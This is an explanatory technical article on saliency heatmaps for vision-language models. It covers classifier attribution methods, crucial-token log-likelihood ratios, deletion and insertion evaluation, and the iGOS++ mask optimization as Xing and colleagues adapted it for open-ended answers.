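# Where large vision-language models look when answering open-ended questions: heatmap analysis beyond classification

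## Heatmaps for image classifiers, and what changes when a model writes its answer

A heatmap gives every region of an input image a score for how much it mattered to a model's output. Laid over the image as a colour scale, usually with red for high scores, it shows which parts of the picture the output depended on. Researchers developed heatmaps, also called saliency maps or attribution maps, for classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of categories. Large vision-language models (LVLMs) instead take an image together with text, typically a question, and write a reply of any length. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) adapted iGOS++, one of the classifier methods, to such replies. Saying that a model "looks" at a region is a figure of speech, meaning that changing the region would change the output.

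### One image, one label, one score

A classifier takes an image and returns a probability for every label on its list. For one label, such as "dog", the network is a function $f$ that turns an image into a single number. Each label has its own heatmap of the image, which shows, for each patch, how that number changes if the patch changes.

Such maps are most useful when a classifier gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, imagine a dataset where only the polar bears are photographed in snow. A classifier could score 100% on polar bears by detecting snow alone, and its accuracy would not show this.

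The older way to get a map uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed how fast the class score moves when each pixel changes slightly, and treated the fast-moving pixels as the important ones. The best-known descendant is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied to the last convolutional layer of a network. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$ (14 by 14 cells in the networks they used), each recording where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over each grid to get a weight, then adds up the grids with those weights and discards negative values:

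$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. This takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, so it is cheap. It also found a real fault: in a classifier that Selvaraju and colleagues had trained to tell doctors from nurses, the maps fell on faces and hairstyles. The training photographs of doctors turned out to be 78% men and those of nurses 93% women. With a rebalanced training set, accuracy on balanced test images rose from 82% to 90%. The drawback is that gradients require access to the network's internals, and they describe tiny changes. As Gu, Wang and colleagues point out in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), sensitivity to a small nudge does not establish that a region is enough to support the output.

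Perturbation methods edit the image instead of computing gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced the sliding square with thousands of random masks, each hiding about half the image in soft-edged blotches. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. The method requires access only to the model's inputs and outputs, but it used 4,000 masked copies of each image for one network and 8,000 for another.

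### Testing a heatmap

Different methods can produce different heatmaps for the same output, so researchers need a way to choose between them. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that remain standard. The deletion test removes regions from the image in order of their heatmap value, highest first, and plots the model's confidence as regions are removed. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better, because a good map gives its highest values to the regions whose removal lowers confidence most. The insertion test starts from a baseline image with the information removed, usually by heavy blurring, and restores regions in the same order, so a larger area under the confidence curve is better.

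In an invented example, the model gives its label a probability of 0.90 on the real image and 0.05 on the blurred one. Heatmap A ranks the object first, while heatmap B ranks part of the background first.

| Share of the image removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, removing | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B, removing | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
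| A, restoring | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B, restoring | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

If straight lines join the points, the area is the step width, 0.2, times the sum of the values, with the two end values halved. A's deletion score is therefore 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025) = 0.245, and its insertion score is 0.725. B scores 0.605 and 0.365, which is worse on both. Xing and colleagues also rescale confidence so that the real image counts as 1 and the baseline as 0, which makes models with different raw confidence comparable. With this rescaling, A's scores become about 0.23 and 0.79. Real gaps between methods tend to be smaller than in this example. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 classifier, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.123 and 0.677.

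The weak point of both tests is that they must replace any part of the image they remove, and the replacement can itself affect the prediction. Dabkowski and Gal note that a green patch may suggest grass to the classifier and raise the probability of "giraffe". Petsiuk and colleagues found that an oval region pasted onto a blank canvas can pass for a balloon, so they restore regions onto a blurred image instead. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the Oregon State University team behind iGOS++, describes a further problem with deletion: a mask can wreck a prediction by altering a few pixels in an unnatural way, without covering what the network relies on. The team therefore gives insertion much more weight.

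The two tests try to measure faithfulness, which is how well a heatmap matches what the model's output depended on. Plausibility is how well it matches what a person would consider relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call it dangerous to confuse the two. The Oregon State team found an example in a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Grad-CAM's map highlighted the chest, as a doctor would expect, but the finer map from iGOS++ sometimes highlighted a character printed in the corner of the image. When the team blurred the chest and left only the character sharp, the network still returned COVID-19. The iGOS++ map was therefore the faithful one, although anyone judging by eye would have chosen Grad-CAM's. In several of the team's user studies, simple heatmaps also raised people's trust in a network while leaving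 them no better, and sometimes worse, at predicting its output.

Faithfulness has no direct measure, since nobody can observe a model's decision process and compare the map with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, makes the point that every test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that conclusions can change with the task and the model. Deletion and insertion are themselves proxies for two different properties. A region is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if showing it alone preserves the answer. Gu and colleagues put numbers on both. For a set of regions $S$ out of all regions $U$,

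$$\mathrm{Suff}(S) = f(x_S), \qquad \mathrm{Necc}(S) = 1 - f(x_{U \setminus S})$$

where $x_S$ is the image with only $S$ visible and $x_{U \setminus S}$ is the image with only $S$ hidden.

Dabkowski and Gal use a photograph of several seals to show how much the smallest sufficient region can differ from the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. The classifier is over 90% confident of "seal" when it sees only a small piece of one animal's face with whiskers. That piece isn't necessary, because the other seals remain when it is removed. Destroying the prediction requires removing a much larger area that includes all the seals. This kind of redundancy is common. The Oregon State team searched 5,000 ImageNet photographs for small regions that alone kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. In about 80% of the photographs, a region covering no more than a fifth of the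 pixels was enough. About 30% had more than one such region with almost no overlap, and for those a single heatmap leaves out a region from which the classifier could have reached the same label.

### How a vision-language model writes an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on LVLMs, describes an LVLM as a vision encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. The encoder cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and its layers then mix information between the vectors.

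The joining part, or connector, converts those vectors into a form the language model can process. In LLaVA, the open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the connector was a single trainable matrix that turned each patch vector into one of the same size as the vectors that represent words. Later versions use a small neural network instead (*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The connector's output vectors are called visual tokens, and they sit next to the question's tokens in the model's input.

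The language model then writes one token at a time. At step $t$ it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and starts again. Xing and colleagues write this as

$$a_t \sim P(a_t \mid a_1, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1};\, I, Q)$$

where $I$ is the image, $Q$ the question and $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$ the answer so far. Every token after the first thus depends on the image, the question and the model's own earlier words. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities.

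### What there is to explain in a written answer

In this design, a visual token corresponds less closely to a place in the image than the grid of patches suggests. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution*, stress that visual tokens are no longer independent local patches after the model has processed them, because each also contains information from its neighbours and the rest of the image. A high score on one token may therefore reflect evidence elsewhere in the image. The correspondence is even weaker in some LVLMs. LLaVA-OneVision crops the image and processes it at several resolutions, and Cambrian merges the features of four different encoders. Two of the existing methods that Xing and colleagues wanted to compare assume transformer encoders and could not run on Cambrian.

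A written answer also lacks the single score that a classifier provides. Early systems for answering questions about images didn't have this problem, because they were classifiers that picked one answer from a list of about 1,000. Selvaraju and colleagues asked one of them for the colour of a fire hydrant and drew a map for each candidate answer. The map for "red" highlighted the red lower part, the map for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" highlighted the whole hydrant. For image captions, they used the log probability of the entire sentence as the score. Petsiuk and colleagues instead drew separate maps for individual words, such as "horse" and "carriage" in the same caption. Both methods are possible for an LVLM, but neither is obviously right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls attribution for large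 language models largely an open problem, in part because the sensible unit to explain could be a token, a phrase or a whole document. The same input can also produce a different text on the next run, so a heatmap can only apply to one particular answer, which the researcher has to fix in advance.

Scoring the whole answer is a problem because most of its words depend little on the image. In one of Xing and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-OneVision was asked whether a dog's ears were erect or drooping and replied, "The ears of the dog are erect." The question supplies everything up to the last word. Similarly, once a model has written the first piece of "Leonardo da Vinci", the remaining pieces follow almost regardless of the image. If six tokens keep a probability of 0.95 when the image is removed, while the seventh, informative one falls from 0.90 to 0.10, the average over the answer falls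 only from 0.94 to 0.83. A deletion curve based on that average would look nearly flat even for a perfect heatmap.

Mapping each token separately avoids the dilution, but earlier tokens still interfere with the maps of later ones. Liang and colleagues found that a word's map can share spatial patterns with the maps of preceding words, connectors and even punctuation, and can therefore highlight areas unrelated to that word.

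A model can also answer from its language prior, which is what it would say from the text alone. Having learned from large amounts of text, it can call a banana yellow without seeing one. To measure this effect, Xing and colleagues took answers that models had given to real images, replaced each image with a fully blurred one, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. They used benchmarks with questions designed to require the image. On one of these, the 300-question MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 lost less than 30% of its answer probability in 25.3% of cases, compared with 3.3% for Cambrian. The comparison between models is rough because answer probability is a product over tokens and small losses compound. Ten tokens that each lose 7% cut the total by about half, so a model that gives longer answers will tend to appear more dependent on the image.

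If blurring the entire image barely changes the probability, there is almost nothing for a heatmap to explain. No region is necessary, and any region, even an empty one, counts as sufficient. Xing and colleagues therefore kept only the questions for which blurring the image made a clear difference to every model they tested, which left 35% of MMVP.

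## Comparing word probabilities with and without the image

A heatmap for a written answer needs a single score, which should come from the words that depend on the image. Xing and colleagues find those words by scoring the same answer twice. The model first writes its answer $a$ to the question $Q$ about the real image $I$. They then give the model the finished answer with the blurred baseline image $\tilde I$ and record the probability it now assigns to each token. This second step takes only one forward pass because the model generates no new text.

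### The log-likelihood ratio

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) of the whole answer splits exactly into one term per token:

$$\mathrm{LLR} = \log\frac{P(a\mid I,Q)}{P(a\mid \tilde I,Q)} = \sum_{t}\mathrm{LLR}_t, \qquad \mathrm{LLR}_t = \log\frac{P(a_t\mid a_{<t};\,I,Q)}{P(a_t\mid a_{<t};\,\tilde I,Q)}$$

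where $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $a_t$. With natural logarithms, a value of 0 means that the image made no difference to the token, 0.69 means that it doubled the token's probability, and 2.30 means that it raised the probability tenfold. Xing and colleagues keep the tokens whose LLR exceeds a threshold $\alpha$, leave out the first token of the answer, and call the rest crucial tokens. The score $f$ is the summed log probability of the crucial tokens:

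$$\mathcal{K} = \{a_k \mid \mathrm{LLR}_k > \alpha,\; k \neq 1\}, \qquad f = \sum_{a_k\in\mathcal{K}} \log P(a_k\mid a_{<k})$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model answers "The flower is yellow".

| Token | Probability with the image | Probability with the baseline | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| flower | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
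| yellow | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |

The probability of the whole answer falls from 0.68 to 0.07, an LLR of 2.25, and "yellow" accounts for 92% of that LLR. With a threshold of 1, "yellow" is the only crucial token, so the score $f$ is log 0.80 = −0.22 on the real image and log 0.10 = −2.30 on the baseline. The heatmap has to show which regions account for that gap. GLIMPSE and DEX-AR, two methods that use the model's internals, weight the tokens instead of applying a hard threshold.

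### What the rule credits and what it leaves out

When asked who painted a picture, LLaVA-1.5 replied, "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci." When the picture was blurred, it named Vincent van Gogh instead. Yet when Xing and colleagues scored the original answer against the blurred picture, the pieces "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci" kept almost the same probability as before. Nearly all of the name's LLR therefore comes from its first piece, where the model chose the painter. This is reasonable, but a word with a low LLR can still depend on the image, because the LLR holds the earlier words fixed and so misses any influence the image has through them.

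The first token of an answer often loses probability without the image too. Xing and colleagues exclude it because it tends to determine how the sentence is phrased ("Yes, ..." or "The image ..."), so its drop partly reflects a choice of phrasing. As a result, the rule can't handle one-token answers such as "Yes" or "Three", which have no crucial tokens and so leave nothing to map.

The threshold also discards every token that the image made less likely. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) compares token probabilities on a clean image and a very noisy one, and calls tokens "image-negative" if they are clearly more probable with the noisy image. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), which measures visual dependency token by token, attributes words for things that aren't in the picture mainly to the model's language prior. These words would then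 have a low LLR, so the heatmap would also skip some of the words that a user most wants explained.

In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) object to comparing a token's probability only on the blurred and full images, because it can rise and then fall as regions of the image are restored. If the probability were 0.30 on the blurred image, 0.75 with half the regions restored and 0.32 on the full image (invented numbers), the LLR would be only 0.06, although the token clearly responds to the image. They prefer to track the probability across the whole sequence. A high LLR is therefore decent evidence that the image mattered to a token, but a low one is weaker evidence that it didn't.

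### Does selecting tokens improve the heatmap?

Xing and colleagues compared their rule with two alternatives on LLaVA-1.5. One uses the probability of the whole sentence, and the other uses keywords from an off-the-shelf extractor that processes only the text. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better.

| Benchmark and test | Crucial tokens | Whole sentence | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
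| MMVP, deletion | 0.366 | 0.403 | 0.367 |
| MMVP, insertion | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.809 |
| MMStar, deletion | 0.292 | 0.286 | 0.302 |
| MMStar, insertion | 0.953 | 0.906 | 0.931 |
| CV-Bench, deletion | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.402 |
| CV-Bench, insertion | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.899 |

The gains from using crucial tokens are small and mixed. The whole sentence does slightly better on MMStar deletion and CV-Bench insertion, and keywords are about level with the crucial tokens on both MMVP scores and on CV-Bench deletion. The crucial tokens have their clearest advantages on insertion, where they beat keywords by 0.066 on CV-Bench and the whole sentence by 0.047 on MMStar. The comparison has no error margins, so differences of a few thousandths probably mean nothing.

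Whole sentences may do so well under the LLR because tokens that don't depend on the image add nearly the same amount to the log probability whichever regions are visible. They shift the score without changing which regions matter. In the flower example, the log probability of the full sentence changes by 2.25 between the two images, and "yellow" accounts for 2.08 of that. Averaging the raw token probabilities would dilute the signal much more, but the ablation doesn't include that variant. I expect selecting tokens to help most in long answers, where many small, irrelevant changes add up.

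### Which words depend on the image

Lee and Hwang (2026) computed the same log-ratio, with the same kind of blurred baseline, for answers in LLaVA-1.5's training data in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*. Among their examples, "black" scores 6.08, meaning the image made it over 400 times as likely. "Lying" scores 5.99 and "white" 3.59, while "a", "of" and "which" score between 0.00 and 0.03. Across the dataset, nouns and verbs average higher than particles and symbols.

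In another test, the answer stayed the same while the picture changed. For "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl", the measure averaged 0.923 per token with the matching photograph, 0.409 with a cat of a different colour, and −0.520 with a dog. The measure therefore depends on whether the picture supports the text, not only on whether there is a picture.

These results fit the intuition that descriptive words need the image and grammatical words don't, but in *FG-TRACER*, Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues (2026) found a less clear pattern. They left the image intact and blocked attention, the mechanism through which tokens draw information from one another, between the text tokens and the visual tokens, nine layers at a time. They measured how far the probability of each word fell in correct answers from LLaVA-1.5, LLaMA 3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL. They included only words that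 the models used often.

In LLaVA-1.5's photo captions, the word whose probability dropped most without the image was "that", at 82%, followed by "another" at 70%. For Qwen2.5-VL it was "while", at 66%. "Food" dropped only 1% in LLaVA-1.5's captions, because it usually came in stock phrases such as "a plate of food". In step-by-step answers about charts, "examine" dropped 77% for LLaMA 3.2-Vision. Articles and prepositions such as "a", "of" and "to" had some of the smallest drops throughout.

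Saporita and colleagues conclude that words for spatial, temporal and procedural relations depend most on the image. That fits "near" and "next" but is less convincing for "that" and "while". These words may instead be branching points: after "a man on a bench", whether the caption continues with "while" depends on whether anything else is happening in the picture. If so, they resemble the first token of an answer, which Xing and colleagues exclude for much the same reason, though their rule doesn't exclude branching points later in the sentence. A heatmap of such a word would be hard to interpret, since no object in the image corresponds to "while". Blocking attention also differs from blurring the image and may disturb the model in ways that have little to do with the picture, so the percentages can't be converted into LLRs.

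The studies do agree that some words depend on the image more than others. *Not All Tokens See Equally* reports that few words in answers to visual mathematics problems depend strongly on the image, and that dependence is higher on average for words that GPT-5 had marked as impossible to infer without it.

### How many answers depend on the image

Xing and colleagues also used the ratio for whole answers, to check how much three models depended on the image. They tested the models on MMVP, MMStar (1,500 questions that human reviewers had checked for dependence on the image) and CV-Bench (2,638 questions on basic visual skills such as counting and judging depth). Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that lost less than 30%, 30–70%, and more than 70% of their probability when the image was blurred. The third figure is 100% minus the first two.

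| Model | MMVP | MMStar | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 25.3 / 16.3 / 58.4 | 7.5 / 10.4 / 82.1 | 8.9 / 18.5 / 72.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 16.3 / 15.0 / 68.7 | 4.7 / 5.7 / 89.6 | 13.6 / 20.2 / 66.2 |
| Cambrian | 3.3 / 7.3 / 89.4 | 4.2 / 5.0 / 90.8 | 1.1 / 2.3 / 96.6 |

In every cell, most answers depended heavily on the image. LLaVA-1.5's weak result on MMVP may be due to its image encoder, CLIP, because the benchmark consists of images that CLIP fails to tell apart. If CLIP never passes on the relevant detail, blurring that detail has little effect on the answer.

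These figures are for whole answers, so they still make models with longer answers look more dependent on the image. Saporita and colleagues correct for length by taking the $L$-th root of the probability of an $L$-token answer, which gives a typical loss per token. By that measure, a ten-token answer whose probability falls by 70% overall loses about 11% per token.

Lee and Hwang's results for CV-Bench look very different, with scores centred near zero. Their scores for two other benchmarks, GQA and SQA, lean negative. I think most of the disagreement comes from whose answers each group scored. Xing and colleagues scored text that the models had written when given the real image. The expected LLR of text sampled that way can't be negative, because it equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Lee and Hwang scored reference answers,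 which the model might never have written, and used a version of LLaVA-1.5 that hadn't yet been trained on instructions.

Before their heatmap experiments, Xing and colleagues kept only the questions where blurring had a clear effect on every model. This left 47% of MMStar (about 700 questions), 34% of CV-Bench (about 900) and 35% of MMVP (about 105). They give no numerical cut-off for "clear", but it was probably stricter than a 70% loss. On MMStar, the shares of answers that lost less than 70% add up to 37.5% across the three models, so a 70% cut-off would have kept at least 62.5% of the questions if the filter had used the same answers and models as the table.

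Some filter of this kind is unavoidable for two reasons. If an answer ignores the image, there is nothing to map. The rescaled deletion and insertion scores also divide by the difference between the real image and the baseline, so they become unstable when that difference is small.

But because of the filter, the later comparisons of where the models look, and of whether correct answers go with sensible regions, hold only for the minority of questions on which all the models needed the image. The filter excludes questions that Cambrian answered from the image and LLaVA-1.5 answered from its language prior, where one would expect the two models to differ most. The rate at which models give correct answers for irrelevant reasons could therefore be quite different on the full benchmarks.

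### Getting the answer right without the image

The LLR measures the probability of one exact wording. Without the image, a model may phrase its answer differently and still be right, so a large LLR doesn't show that the question required the image. Several recent studies test this directly by measuring accuracy without the image.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, gave the text of multiple-choice questions to Qwen2-7B, a language model with no image input. It scored 24.2 on MMStar, about what guessing would give, and 47.3 on CV-Bench, where guessing gives about 42. After they trained it on the text from part of each benchmark and tested it on the rest, its score rose to 60.3 on CV-Bench but only to 29.5 on MMStar. The questions contain patterns that a model can learn. For example, in those asking which object is closer, books were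 the right answer in 60 of 64 cases and a bookcase in none of 42. Xing and colleagues removed the answer choices, which takes away some of these cues, but a model that has learned that books are usually closer could still use that pattern in a free-form reply.

On other benchmarks, models can answer many more questions without the image. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, ran five models on 18 benchmarks without the images. The models answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7% of the 23,250 questions because they could be answered from the text alone.

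*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, on six benchmarks without supplying the images. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They often described the missing images in detail, in prose that looked no different from their descriptions of real ones. Reading an answer is therefore a poor way to tell whether the image influenced it. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's distribution of responses with and without the image. The LLR makes a similar comparison for a single answer.

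Removing the whole image doesn't show how much of it a model needs. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested partial removal on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present. When they deleted a random 75% of the visual tokens, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell by only about 3%. With no image, the accuracy of the seven models they tested dropped to between 50% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The models needed the image to answer these questions, but apparently not much of it.

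Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because the encoder mixes information between visual tokens, so the remaining tokens still carry some of what the deleted ones contained. Blacking out 75% of the picture before the encoder could mix its information lowered scores far more. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 94% to 76%, which is still well above chance.

They then edited only the object that the question asked about, in pictures where the correct answer was yes. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes for 97% of the original pictures. It still answered yes for 87% when black pixels covered the object, leaving its outline visible, and for 71% when a black box covered the object and its immediate surroundings. In a separate test, they replaced the object with an unrelated one, so the correct answer became no. LLaVA-1.5 still answered yes for 63% of those pictures, compared with 27% to 50% for the other models.

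Each of these edits narrowed the gap between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no", often without changing which was larger. This is a good reason to base heatmaps on probabilities rather than on whether the answer flips. It also means that the answer may depend on more than the object named in the question, so a faithful heatmap for "Yes, there is a cup" might have to mark the table and the plates as well as the cup.

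## Optimizing a mask until the answer changes

For a written answer, the summed log probability of the crucial tokens serves as the single score $f$ that classifier methods need. The next step is to find which image regions $f$ depends on. Even a 32 by 32 grid has 1,024 cells and therefore $2^{1024}$ possible selections, too many to try. iGOS++ instead gives each cell a value that can vary continuously between 0 and 1, and uses gradients to search for good values.

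### Blending an image with its baseline

These numbers form a mask $M$. Each pixel of the edited image is a mixture of the original image $I$ and the baseline image $\tilde I$:

$$\Phi(I,\tilde I,M) = I\odot M + \tilde I\odot(1-M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel, 0 replaces it with the baseline pixel, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. The sign convention is easy to get backwards. The search tries to hide what matters, so important regions end up with low mask values, and the heatmap to display is $1-M$. In the formulas below, $\Phi(M)$ is short for the image with the important regions hidden, and $\Phi(1-M)$ for the image with only those regions visible.

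The idea of searching for such a mask comes from a 2017 method by Fong and Vedaldi, which Qi, Khorram and Li (2019) improved in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*. Both methods turn the deletion test into a minimization problem:

$$\min_M\; f(\Phi(M)) + \lambda_1\lVert 1-M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

The first term falls when the mask hides regions that the score depends on. The L1 norm $\lVert 1-M\rVert_1$ adds up how much the mask hides, so the objective rises as the mask hides more. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours compact patches over scattered dots.

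Ordinary gradient descent is slow at this, usually taking hundreds of steps. It can also stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves even though much better masks exist. I-GOS, the method that Qi and colleagues proposed, exploits the fact that the lowest value of $f$ is roughly known in advance: it is close to the score of the baseline image, where every mask value is 0. At each step, I-GOS computes the gradient at about 20 points between the all-zero mask and the current one, and averages them:

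$$\nabla^{IG} f(M) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\partial f\big(\Phi(\tfrac{s}{S}M)\big)}{\partial M}, \qquad S = 20$$

These averages, called integrated gradients, point more directly towards the baseline than the gradient at the current mask does. The two penalties keep the search from reaching the baseline. With integrated gradients, 10 to 20 steps were usually enough.

The search can still get stuck, as Qi and colleagues acknowledge. The Oregon State team later compared I-GOS with beam search, which extends several promising selections of cells in parallel. On a 7 by 7 grid, beam search was clearly better at finding small regions that kept the classifier confident. Part of that gap comes from the objective, because I-GOS looks for regions whose removal hurts the prediction, and these may not be enough on their own to keep the classifier confident.

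### Adding the insertion test

I-GOS also had the known weakness of deletion. It tended to find masks that destroy a prediction without covering what the classifier relies on, so showing only the hidden region doesn't restore the prediction. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* calls these adversarial masks. They resemble adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the classifier's output. The problem gets worse at higher resolutions because a finer mask has more values to adjust.

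Khorram, Lawson and Li addressed this in *iGOS++* (2020) by adding the insertion test to the search. Their method uses one mask for deletion, $M_x$, another for insertion, $M_y$, and their product $M = M_x\odot M_y$ for both:

$$\min_{M_x,M_y}\; f(\Phi(M_x)) - f(\Phi(1-M_y)) + f(\Phi(M)) - f(\Phi(1-M)) + g(M)$$

where $g(M)$ contains the penalties. The terms with minus signs reward a high score when only the marked regions are visible. Since low values mean "hide", the product is low wherever either mask is low, so the final heatmap marks everything that at least one of the two tests picked out. On ImageNet classifiers, the insertion score rose from 59% to 72% for masks of 28 by 28 and 224 by 224, and from 66% to 73% for masks of 7 by 7.

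The Oregon State team used two further tricks against adversarial masks. They added fresh random noise to the image at each step of the integrated gradient, which helped most at high resolution. They also replaced total variation with a bilateral version (BTV) that takes account of the picture:

$$\mathrm{BTV}(M) = \sum_u e^{-\nabla I(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\lVert\nabla M(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta$$

Here $\nabla I(u)$ and $\nabla M(u)$ are the changes in the image and the mask at pixel $u$, while $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are settings. The exponential is close to 1 in an evenly coloured area and close to 0 at a sharp edge. The penalty therefore applies in full when the mask changes halfway across an evenly coloured object, but is very small when the mask changes at the object's outline.

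### What Xing and colleagues changed

The version for LVLMs has a shorter objective:

$$\min_M\; f(\Phi(M)) - f(\Phi(1-M)) + \lambda_1\lVert 1-M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 e^{-\gamma t}\lVert 1-M\rVert_2 + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{BTV}(M)$$

where $t$ is the step number and $\gamma$ sets how fast the L2 term fades. The default weights are $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_3 = 10$. The example command in the code that Xing and colleagues released sets the mask size to 32 and runs only five iterations.

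The score $f$ now comes from the crucial tokens, which all share one map, so if an answer mentions a dome and a river, the map doesn't show which region goes with which word. Because $f$ uses a logarithm, pushing a token's probability from 0.01 down to 0.0001 lowers $f$ by 4.6, slightly more than the 4.4 from pushing it from 0.80 down to 0.01. The search can therefore lower $f$ as much by making an already unlikely word even less likely as by overturning the model's choice of word.

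Xing and colleagues replace the pair of masks with a single mask. They argue that LVLM answers often depend on several parts of an image, which makes the original objective hard to optimize. In their ablation on LLaVA-1.5, the single mask was faster, averaging 7.4 seconds per sample compared with 19.1 for separate masks. However, separate masks scored better on five of six measures, by 0.008 to 0.019, and worse only on MMVP deletion, by 0.007.

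The limitation of using a single mask is clearest when the image contains redundant evidence. In the photograph of several seals, the mask must cover every seal for the deletion test, but one whiskered face is enough for the insertion test. A single mask is therefore a compromise between two regions that two masks could find separately.

The decaying L2 term is a form of graduated non-convexity. This method starts with a smoother, bowl-shaped version of the problem, which has a single lowest point, and gradually restores the real problem so that the search begins from a reasonable place. As written, though, the term is small from the start. A mask's L2 norm never exceeds its L1 norm, so with the default weights the term adds at most a tenth as much as the L1 penalty.

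The term's measured benefit is also small. Removing it worsened deletion on MMVP from 0.366 to 0.381 and insertion from 0.811 to 0.794, but made almost no difference on MMStar and CV-Bench. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 1 worsened deletion scores to between 0.42 and 0.52 on the three benchmarks, which gives some support to Chen and colleagues' description of the method as "parameter-sensitive".

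The remaining changes deal with the architecture of LVLMs. Cambrian sends the image through four encoders, so Xing and colleagues apply one mask to the image before any encoder receives it. LLaVA-OneVision first crops the image into pieces, using image-processing code that gradients can't pass through. The search uses gradients to measure how $f$ responds to each mask value, so they rewrite the cropping as equivalent tensor operations that let gradients through. They then crop the mask the same way as the image.

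The method also avoids one of the problems with visual tokens, which is that a token contains information from elsewhere in the image. The mask edits pixels before any of this mixing happens, and the heatmap never assigns a score to a token.

### A four-region example

Suppose, with invented numbers, an image has four regions, A to D, and the crucial tokens of an answer have a log probability of −0.2 with the full image and −3.0 with the baseline. Hiding A gives −2.6, and showing only A gives −0.5. Hiding B gives −0.3, and showing only B gives −2.9. Each hidden region adds a penalty of 1, and the other penalties are left out.

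| Regions marked as important | $f$ with them hidden | $f$ with only them shown | Difference | Area penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | −3.0 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| A | −2.6 | −0.5 | −2.1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| B | −0.3 | −2.9 | 2.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| All four | −3.0 | −0.2 | −2.8 | 4 | 1.2 |

The search minimizes the total, so it picks A. Marking B is worse than marking nothing, because it adds 1 to the total and improves the difference by only 0.2.

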